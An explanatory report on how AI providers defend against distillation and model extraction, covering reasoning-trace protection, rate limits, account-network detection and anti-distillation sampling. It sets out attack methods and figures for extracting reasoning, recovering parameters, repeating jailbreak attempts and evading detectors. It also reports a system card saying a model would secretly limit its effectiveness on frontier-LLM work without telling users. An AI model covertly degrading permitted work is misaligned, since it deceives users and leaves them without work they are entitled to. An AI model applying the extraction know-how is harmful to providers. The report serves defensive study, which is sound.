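OpenAI adopted similar protections with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that the API links protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If the caller changes an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can't read the new models' reasoning, and OpenAI limits the reuse of that reasoning between sessions and organisations.

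OpenAI also trains the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers. One set of classifiers screens inputs, and another screens outputs. The output classifiers also check the data that a model sends to tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the visible reply.

OpenAI tested the result with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses, using six models as attackers. The table gives the average success rates and how much they fell.

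| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

If these rates apply to single attempts, 1,000 attempts on an earlier request would once have yielded 540 traces and would now yield two. Distillation usually needs thousands of traces, so even an imperfect defence can make it much more expensive. Because an attacker would switch to whichever route works best, the 60-fold fall in the best rate, from 54.0% to 0.9%, is a better guide to the overall gain than the 270-fold figure.

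That factor lies within the range Anthropic reported, but OpenAI tested attacks it had generated itself, while Anthropic estimated what real distillers obtained. OpenAI's test has the advantage of a known number of attacks, but it can't show what a patient human attacker would achieve. Like Anthropic's estimate, it also comes from the company selling the model.

### What summaries and answers still teach

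Even if a provider protects the reasoning trace perfectly, customers still see the text they pay for. OpenAI tested how much this matters by training copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool exchanges that users normally see.

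After the first round of fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. Both students were then trained further with reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with exact traces then led only at the highest level of computing power tested, and that the other student did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* makes clear that this means computing power used while answering, not during training.

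The study supports a fairly narrow version of OpenAI's conclusion that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. Exact traces helped most when the student could spend a lot of computation on each problem, as an attacker with a difficult target realistically might. Under tighter limits, the student given only the visible material did better. Tool exchanges may explain part of this, since a record of which files a model opened, which commands it ran and what it changed already shows many of the steps in its work.

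Summaries can also help a developer reconstruct a plausible reasoning trace. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 56.8% on the maths test MATH-500 after training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. It scored 77.6% when trained on traces reconstructed from the same material. On JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the score rose from 11.7% to 42.3%. Reconstruction made the answers and summaries much more useful for training, but the lower scores come from a model already trained on them, so the results don't show how much either version improved on the original model.

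Final answers alone are harder to train a student model on. A developer could give another model the question and the answer and have it write the missing steps. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 than those trained on reasoning written without it. Most of the damage came from examples that stated the known answer early and then justified it, which gave the student little practice in deriving answers. Instructing the writing model to derive the result first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

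Training on reasoning written without the answer caused no such damage. The student scored 95.1%, compared with 95.2% before training. It had so little room to improve that this experiment can't show how much a weaker student would gain, but the result suggests a better use for a teacher's answers. The student can attempt each problem without seeing the answer, and the developer can keep the attempts that reach the same result as the teacher. *RECAST* describes an older method, STaR, that trains a model on its own successful reasoning in this way. If a student solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 independent attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The student doesn't need the teacher's trace, but it must be able to solve the problem occasionally, and a correct result can still come from faulty reasoning.

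## Rate limits and the number of queries an attack needs

A developer can run a student model on private machines, but anyone who wants a commercial model's answers has to send requests to its provider. Providers limit how many requests an account may send. Whether these limits stop an attack depends on how many requests it needs and how many accounts the attacker has.

### How providers count requests

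An account normally has to stay under several limits at once. The main ones cap requests per minute and tokens per minute. Some models also have a daily limit, and a spending cap limits total cost, usually over a month. OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits* gives the example of an account that may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each use up the request limit, even though they contain only 2,000 tokens.

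Anthropic enforces its limits with the token-bucket algorithm. The "tokens" in this name are permits to send something, not pieces of text. Suppose a bucket holds up to 10 permits and gains one every second, which amounts to 60 requests a minute. Each request uses one permit. If a caller with a full bucket sends 15 requests at once, the server accepts 10 and rejects five with an error. Three seconds later the bucket has three permits, so the caller can send three more requests. With a capacity of C permits and a refill rate of r per minute, the most requests a caller can send in t minutes is

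C + r × t

The capacity matters for short bursts. Over an attack that lasts for days, it makes almost no difference, and only the refill rate counts.

Providers count tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company has separate limits for input and output, and on its current models input read from a cache doesn't count. A developer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can therefore process ten million if 80% of them come from the cache. OpenAI counts the larger of the request's estimated size and the maximum output length the caller has set, so setting that maximum needlessly high wastes part of the limit. Failed requests also count, so repeatedly resending a rejected request only prolongs the wait.

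OpenAI and Anthropic apply these limits to a developer's whole organisation, and Google applies them to a project, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. All of a product's end users share the same limits, so one person can use up the quota of a product with thousands of customers. OpenAI advises developers to set a limit for each end user, and to block or review anyone who exceeds it.

Batch processing has its own limits. A developer who doesn't need immediate answers can submit a large file of requests, which the provider processes when it has capacity. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and an account in its lowest standard tier can have 200,000 waiting at a time. The query rate then depends on how fast Anthropic processes the queue.

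### What the limits are now

All three providers sort accounts into tiers. The table gives the standard limits for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. Google's figures are from July. Google publishes its spending limits but shows request and token limits only to the account holder.

| Provider and tier | How an account qualifies | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending limit |
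|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 a month |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 a month |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 a month |
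| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 a month |
| Google Tier 1 | Billing account linked | – | – | $10 per 10 minutes, $250 in all |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | – | – | $200 per 10 minutes, $2,000 in all |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | – | – | $200 per 10 minutes, $20,000 to over $100,000 in all |

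Anthropic may also put a new organisation in an Evaluation tier, which has lower, unpublished limits. These limits rise automatically as the account builds up a history, and Anthropic describes them as a measure against fraud and abuse. Google's waiting periods have a similar effect, because a new account can't pay to skip them. OpenAI's published tiers have no waiting period. An account moves up as soon as it has bought enough credit, and $500 is enough to reach the highest published limits.

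These limits have risen. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI had raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. That tier now allows a million on OpenAI's most capable models. Willison also noted that Anthropic's top tier at the time allowed two million input tokens a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows the same number for Opus 5.5. Reaching a higher tier has also become cheaper. In September 2026, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Rate limits* still listed five paid tiers and required $1,000 in payments for the highest one.

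Providers need high limits because honest customers send a lot of traffic, especially when a model works through a task in dozens of steps. Providers say they set limits not only to prevent abuse but also to share capacity fairly, keep servers from overloading and protect customers from unexpected bills.

### How long an attack takes

If an attack needs N requests, each account may send r requests a minute, and the attacker has a accounts, the time in minutes is

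T = N / (r × a)

For long answers, the token limit usually matters more than the request limit. Suppose a caller wants a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5. In the Start tier, the request limit would allow 4,000 answers a minute, but the output limit of 400,000 tokens a minute allows only 200. The job therefore takes about three and a half days instead of a little over four hours. On Claude Fable 5.1, which has an output limit of 100,000 tokens a minute in the same tier, it takes about two weeks. A provider can thus slow down the copying of its most capable model without restricting the others.

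The spending cap can be tighter still. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, so an account in OpenAI's Grow tier that used its full 40 million tokens a minute would spend at least $320 a minute and reach its monthly spending cap of $200,000 in less than ten and a half hours. Over a month, the account can average only about 1.4% of its per-minute token limit.

Some attacks need so few requests that none of these limits matters. In the 2023 experiments on prompt extraction, researchers sent at most 105 requests for each hidden prompt, which would take less than two hours at one request a minute. At the same rate, collecting the thousand reasoning traces in the earlier maths experiment would take about 17 hours if every request produced a trace.

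### Parameter recovery at different limits

Recovering a model's last layer takes far more requests. Carlini and colleagues counted both the tokens their attack uses, which determine its price, and the queries, which determine how long it takes. In the earlier example of a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the cheapest method needs about 26 million requests. That takes about 43 hours at 10,000 requests a minute, or about 36 days at 500 a minute.

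The table extends this to the slower methods, using the query rates that Carlini and colleagues measured. The 500-a-minute column is only illustrative, since OpenAI's lowest paid tier now allows 5,000 a minute.

| What the caller can use | Requests | At 500 a minute | At 5,000 a minute | At 10,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and top five log-probabilities | 26 million | 36 days | 3.6 days | 43 hours |
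| Logit bias and top log-probability | 102 million | 142 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| Logit bias only, best search | 379 million | 526 days | 53 days | 26 days |
| Logit bias only, simple search | 1.02 billion | 3.9 years | 142 days | 71 days |

The estimate for the method that needs the fewest queries fits the team's results. The team recovered the last layer of babbage, which also has a hidden dimension of 2,048, with fewer than 40 million queries. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo would need at most 400 million, which would take about four weeks at 10,000 queries a minute, or 18 months at 500.

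A rate limit is more useful when the provider also restricts the interface. After OpenAI's change in 2024, only the searches without log-probabilities still worked. At the same rate limit, the example attack would then take 26 days instead of 43 hours. An attack that takes weeks gives the provider more time to notice it, and the provider may withdraw the model before the attack finishes.

A limit on requests alone may not account for how much information each request returns. Carlini and colleagues collected scores at several positions of a reply, which reduced the number of requests in proportion. With 50 positions per reply, the 26 million requests in the example become about 512,000, which take 51 minutes at 10,000 a minute. The token total also falls, from about 230 million to 30 million, because each request has a fixed overhead of several tokens. A token limit therefore wouldn't make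 up for the weakness of the request limit, and a provider would have to limit the number of scores it returns.

Finally, the caller can use more accounts. Ten accounts limited to 500 requests a minute each would cut the 36 days to 3.6. A caller without log-probabilities or logit bias could try to estimate the scores by sampling, with about 100 million draws per prompt. For 2,048 prompts, this would take 39 years on one account at 10,000 requests a minute, but about four days on 3,500 accounts. At eight input tokens per request and $8 per million tokens, the draws would cost over $13 million however many accounts the caller used, and would still give only rough estimates.

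### Distillation spread over thousands of accounts

Distillers do use thousands of accounts. Anthropic has published enough figures for four of its reported campaigns to work out an average per account:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
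| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures, and the real traffic was probably less even. Some accounts may have closed early while others sent most of the requests. The figure for Zhipu also assumes that all of the cleaning went through the 273 accounts Anthropic identified.

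Alibaba's average of 860 requests a day comes to 0.6 a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 1,000 requests a minute on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models Alibaba was copying. Moonshot's accounts sent about one request every four hours.

The operators probably didn't need this many accounts to get around the rate limits. At today's limits, a single account in Anthropic's Build tier could send 7.2 million short requests a day to those two models, more than twice Alibaba's peak. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the output limit would matter more, but three accounts in the Scale tier would be enough. Spreading the traffic across more accounts made each one look ordinary and limited the loss when Anthropic closed some. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

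A much lower limit, such as 100 requests per account per day, would have forced Alibaba to use 30,000 accounts to match its peak. But a programmer who gives a coding assistant 20 tasks a day, with 40 model calls per task, sends 800 requests, nearly as many as one of Alibaba's accounts. A company with 100 such programmers sends 80,000 a day from a single organisation. A limit low enough to obstruct distillers like Alibaba would make the API useless to these customers, and it still wouldn't affect Moonshot.

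The monthly spending cap would have been a tighter constraint. An account that sends 860 requests a day sends about 25,800 a month, so a $500 cap allows an average of 1.9 cents per request. At $8 per million tokens, that pays for about 2,400 input tokens and no output, so long coding sessions would soon reach the cap. The operator could get around this with more accounts or stolen keys. Anthropic says the proxy services behind these campaigns often use credentials taken from legitimate companies, whose accounts may already be in a high tier.

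A spending cap protects the owner of a stolen key. In one case, extortionists stole an AI API key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Providers let developers set their own spending limits below the tier's cap, and Anthropic also allows separate limits for different parts of an organisation. A company that normally spends $2,000 a month can set its limit at $3,000, so that a thief can't run up a bill of $200,000.

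A per-account limit can therefore slow a single operator and contain the damage from one stolen key. It can't limit the total that a network of accounts collects unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, which the next section discusses. The accounts in the first three campaigns that Anthropic reported, in February, had each sent fewer than 700 requests in total on average.

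### Repeated attempts at misuse

Someone who wants a model to do something forbidden may need only one successful answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that safeguards that stop nearly all individual attempts are much weaker against repeated ones. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the formula given earlier for recovering training text also applies. By that formula, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs roughly 3,000 attempts, which would take a month at a limit of 100 a day but less than a minute at a limit of 5,000 a minute.

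Real attempts are neither identical nor independent, so the formula can overestimate an attacker's chance of success. OpenAI's paid testers had a success rate of about 0.4% against the trained GPT-5-Mini and made an average of 52 attempts per task. By the formula, they would have broken about 19% of the tasks, but they broke 11.7%. Their successes were presumably concentrated on the easier tasks, and some of the harder ones would have withstood many more attempts.

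Attackers can also learn from their successes, so the formula understates the risk. According to Anthropic, one laboratory tested ways of extracting Claude's reasoning with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At 4,000 requests a minute, a test of this size takes three minutes. A limit of 100 requests a day on one account would make it take four months, giving the provider time to fix the weakness, but a network of 3,500 accounts would need only three or four requests from each. Once one attacker finds a technique that works, others can use it without repeating the search.

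The number of attempts also depends on what a failed attempt reveals. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief may have to try all of them if the lock only opens or stays shut. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve the dials separately and needs at most 40 tries. Some API fields, such as log-probabilities, give similar partial feedback. A caller can use a log-probability from a single response to check whether changing a request made a different answer more likely. A caller who sees only text may get the same refusal before and after the change. If the change raised the chance of a different answer from 0.1% to 2%, this caller would have to send the changed request about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

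The refusal categories described earlier also give this kind of feedback. Without them, a caller couldn't tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, because Anthropic gives both the same stop reason.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the system card said that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologized in a statement to *Wired* and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions were meant to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the US lead in chips and software, and did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Hiding the safeguard would have made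 it harder to probe, but Anthropic was right to give up the secrecy, because a researcher with a poor result could not have told whether the idea was bad or the safeguard had weakened Claude's answer.

Rate limits work better when each attempt is less likely to succeed. If the best attack in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 0.9% of attempts, collecting 1,000 traces takes about 111,000 attempts, compared with about 1,850 under the earlier safeguards. An account in OpenAI's lowest paid tier could still send 111,000 requests in 22 minutes.

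A provider could limit the share of an account's requests that its classifiers block. Anthropic says its reasoning classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, an honest account that sends 860 requests a day would have less than one blocked on average, while an attacker who sends as many with a 0.9% success rate would have more than 850 blocked. The limit has to apply to the share rather than the total because a large developer could have more than 850 false alarms. An attacker could respond by mixing in ordinary requests, but would need to send and pay for about 84,000 of them to bring 850 blocked requests below a limit of 1%.

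### Limits on a single prompt

A provider can hinder parameter recovery by limiting how many scores a caller can read for any one prompt, instead of limiting total traffic. A caller who can read only 1,000 scores per prompt can never recover more than 1,000 independent directions from the responses, however many prompts they try.

Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting logit-bias requests per prompt to a fifth of the hidden dimension the provider wants to protect, since each request reveals at most five scores. For a hidden dimension of 2,048, that allows 409 requests, which reveal at most 2,045 scores. Few honest developers would notice the limit, because a classifier that uses logit bias to restrict its answers normally sends a different text each time, and each new prompt has its own count.

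One drawback the team points out is that a limit based on the model's hidden dimension reveals that dimension. If the API stops a caller after 409 requests, the caller can multiply by five and guess that the dimension is 2,048. The provider therefore has to set the limit independently of the dimension, for example by using the same low limit for all its models.

The provider also has to count how often callers send each prompt, although the basic chat interface keeps no record between requests. The provider could store a hash of each prompt instead of the text, but it would still need a separate count for every prompt sent with a logit bias.

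Counting each account's requests separately wouldn't be enough, because a caller can create false identities and divide the work among them. Six accounts could send 2,454 requests instead of 409 and read more than 12,000 scores. The provider would have to keep one count per prompt across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk. Suppose a caller guesses a prompt that another company might be using and sends it repeatedly with a logit bias. If the API stops the caller after 300 requests instead of 409, the caller learns that other people have sent the same prompt 109 times. This resembles the leak from shared prompt caches, except that the count might persist for longer. One customer could also use up the shared allowance for a common prompt and block everyone else who sends it.

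A limit of this kind does nothing against distillers, who usually send a different prompt each time.

### Higher prices and charges for blocked requests

Attackers can get around rate limits by dividing an attack among more accounts, but that doesn't make the attack cheaper. Raising the price of every request by one cent would have added more than $1.5 million to the cost of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A large company could pay that for valuable training data. Honest customers would pay the increase too, and a start-up making a million requests a month would owe an extra $10,000 a month.

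A charge on a particular request field would affect fewer people. Carlini and colleagues spent $12 recovering the last layer of babbage. If each request with a logit bias cost an extra tenth of a cent, the 26 million requests in the example would cost about $26,000 more. A developer who used logit bias 100,000 times a month would pay an extra $100. The charge works against parameter recovery because the attack needs far more requests of one kind than an ordinary product does.

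Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. It bills these refusals at the model's usual rates if their category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction". The company says that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026. Other refusals before any output, such as those in the "cyber" category, are free but still count against the rate limit. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the caller pays for the input and for the output already sent.

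The effect depends on the length of the requests, because a user pays only for the input when a request is refused without output. At an example price of $8 per million input tokens, 12,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens cost $96, which is unlikely to stop an AI laboratory. If each request contains a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the cost is $4,800. Testing ways to extract reasoning from long coding sessions is therefore more expensive than testing short questions. A user with a stolen card or API key doesn't pay either amount, and the victim may be charged instead.

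Honest developers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. If a developer sends a million requests of 5,000 tokens each and the reasoning classifiers wrongly block 0.1% of them, the blocked requests cost $40 at the same price. The 1,000 missing answers would probably matter more to the developer than the money.

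## Detecting coordinated accounts and degrading copied output

To limit what a network of accounts collects, a provider must first identify which accounts belong together. A single request rarely reveals this. Anthropic gives an example prompt, modelled on ones it has seen distillers use, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A bank or a student could send the same prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest coordination.

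### Linking accounts behind a proxy

Anthropic calls the account networks behind proxy services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their accounts over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. Because they mix their customers' requests, one account might send a distiller's maths problem, a tourist's translation and a programmer's bug report within a minute. The account's payment record identifies at best the proxy, not the customers behind the requests. Zhou and colleagues point out that these customers, in turn, can't verify which model a reseller uses.

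A provider can look for the operator by linking accounts that share something unusual. If accounts A and B use the same payment card, and B and C send the same rare prompt at the same moment, all three may belong to one operator. Anthropic hasn't published its method, but it has named several of the signals it uses. Each can also have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | What Anthropic reported | Possible innocent explanation |
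|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | One company pays for several teams |
| Network and request metadata | These pointed to particular laboratories and staff | A university's students share a network address |
| Repeated prompts | One prompt arrived in tens of thousands of variations | An app sends the same system message with every request |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Scheduled jobs start on the hour |

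When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the lab moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which provided another timing signal. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic has strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. If a convincing false identity cost $20, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000. But a check at sign-up doesn't stop someone using a key stolen from a company that has already passed it. A reseller can also pass the check under its own name and conceal its customers. OpenAI's safety identifier, a label developers can attach to each end user, helps only if the reseller reports it honestly.

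A network that loses its accounts at one provider can use the same payment cards and servers at another. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published information about distillation attacks on their services. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Cloud providers matter because they may hold billing records for accounts that reach Claude through their platforms. However, sharing a mistaken indicator can put an innocent customer under suspicion at several companies at once.

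### A detector for windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that judges 1,500 requests at a time. It uses only their text and works as follows:

1. A small language model converts each request into an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
2. The detector compares the window with 20 random batches of past requests that the provider believes are normal, and averages the 20 results.
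3. It flags the window if the average exceeds a threshold. Only 5% of comparisons between two normal batches exceed that threshold, so the provider needs no examples of attacks to set it.

The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function gives each pair of embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. For batches X and Y,

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

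Suppose requests from normal batches have an average similarity of 0.6, both within a batch and between batches. Comparing two such batches gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. A distiller's requests might have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another but only 0.5 to normal requests, so comparing them with a normal batch gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If a share ρ of the window comes from the distiller and the rest is normal, the expected value is ρ² times what it would be if the whole window came from the distiller. It falls from 0.4 to 0.004 when the share is 10%, and to 0.001 when it is 5%. Larger windows help because they reduce the random variation that can hide such a small value.

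The team paired 14 sets of extraction requests and normal requests. The extraction requests included generated medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal ones included medical chats, news stories and film reviews. The table compares MMD with two of the six alternatives. Mahalanobis distance measures how far requests lie from the average normal request, and PRADA is an older detector designed for image classifiers.

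| Method | False alarms | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The false-alarm rate for MMD is based on only about six mistakes in 2,100 normal windows. Averaging the 20 comparisons keeps the rate low, and with a single comparison it rose to 5.3%.

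Window size matters even more. In a test on five of the pairs, with 5% attack traffic in each window, the detector caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100. The accounts Moonshot used to forward customers' requests each sent about six a day on average, so one account would need about 250 days to fill a window of 1,500. A provider would have to combine the traffic of many accounts, and if it combined unrelated ones, the distiller's share could fall well below 5%. The detector therefore works best when the provider has already linked the accounts in some other way.

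Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who chose requests that looked more normal. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but it stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. These requests were also less useful for training, lowering the student's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. They tested this on only one task, sorting film reviews, and expect that stronger attackers could do better.

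The detector can also fail if the provider's record of normal traffic contains an undetected attack. When extraction requests made up 5% of that record, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of normal windows. When they made up 10%, it wrongly flagged 93.9% of normal windows and missed every window in which 10% of the requests came from the attacker.

These results come from stored datasets, and the detector would probably raise more false alarms on a real API. In the tests, each normal window came from the same source as the normal batches it was compared with. A real API serves hospitals, game studios and law firms, whose requests all differ from the average. None of the 14 sets resembles the reported campaigns, which concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. Moonshot's forwarded requests came from real users, so their text alone might have looked normal.

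### False alarms among a million accounts

A provider with a million innocent accounts would flag 1,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 3,000 at the 0.3% measured for MMD.

As with the reasoning classifiers, the share of flagged accounts that are innocent depends on how common distilling accounts are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of distilling accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of a million innocent ones. If there are 10,000 distilling accounts, it flags 9,000 of them and 1,000 innocent accounts, so 10% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If there are only 100, it flags 90 of them and the same 1,000 innocent accounts, so if a provider closed every flagged account, about 92% of the closed accounts would belong to honest customers.

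Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the detector checks every account daily and its errors are independent from day to day, an innocent account has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of being flagged at least once in a month, so the detector would flag almost 30,000 innocent accounts.

A second signal can remove most of these mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, only ten of the original 1,000 false alarms remain. But the errors may well be related. Students on a programming course might share a network address, send the same exercise and start at the same time, setting off three signals. A provider can also have a person review each flagged account before closing it, which would take 250 hours for 1,000 accounts at 15 minutes each.

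Anthropic says it monitors its own traffic with classifiers, behavioural fingerprints and tools that detect coordinated accounts. It hasn't published detection or false-alarm rates for these methods, so outsiders can't compare them with the experimental detector.

### Altering the text a student learns from

Because detection will miss some accounts, researchers have also tried to make the output less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) alter the probabilities from which a teacher model draws each token of its reasoning, to favor tokens that the teacher would plausibly write but that make a student trained on them worse.

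The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and g the direction in which changing them increases its errors on a chosen task fastest. The method makes a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is very small, so this copy is slightly worse at the task. For each possible next token, it calculates

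Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

If Δ is positive, the worse copy is more likely to write that token, and training on it would push the proxy in the harmful direction. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(token; teacher) / T + λΔ)

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. The effect resembles a logit bias that the provider recalculates for every token. At a temperature of 1, a λΔ of 1 raises a token's probability just as a logit bias of 1 does. The provider computes g once, and each new token then requires running both copies of the proxy.

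Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. At one setting, the teacher still answered 70% correctly, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature also spoils the traces, but doing as much harm to the student this way reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The method worked even though the student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider doesn't need to guess the student's exact design.

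Honest customers get the altered text too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much this harms them, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be unnatural or hard to use.

The benefit may also disappear if the distiller keeps training the student. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces, and they did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted at the strongest setting,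 but that setting made the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

Newer methods alter the text in other ways. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced a student model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to 10%, about what guessing would get. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the most influential parts of a trace, so that a distiller is less likely to notice the changes. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the text, and paraphrasing it with a program didn't undo the damage to the student.

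A low score for one student model doesn't show that a defence will last. *The Distillation Game* (2026) criticises the usual test, in which the distiller trains on everything it receives without adapting. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that stronger attackers later broke many other machine-learning defences that had passed similar tests.

A provider also has less reason to alter reasoning traces if it already hides them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. It could still alter the answer, but that is what the customer paid for. Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving steps out of a proof would hinder a mathematician as much as a distiller.

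### Sharing random numbers between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to draw tokens. Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers. In this method, the provider groups requests by meaning and counts each account's requests in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers, so two accounts that each ask their third question about quadratic equations get the same ones.

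The defence is "lossless" in the sense that each answer an account receives has the same probability as it would without the defence, and the account's answers remain independent of one another. A customer with one account can't tell the difference. Across accounts, however, the answers are related, and they are identical if the prompts are. If 50 accounts each send the same prompt 20 times, their operator gets 20 independent answers instead of 1,000.

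Fewer independent examples make it harder for a student model to generalise. In the simplest version of the method, K accounts that each collect T answers provide only T independent examples in total, and the bound on the student's generalisation error grows by a factor of √K, or about seven for 50 accounts. The protection is weaker when a campaign covers many subjects, because fewer of its requests fall into the same groups.

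The team tested the method with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, as the teacher. The teacher generated answers to ten wordings of each question. Wordings in the same group shared random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for errors in the grouping.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
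| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

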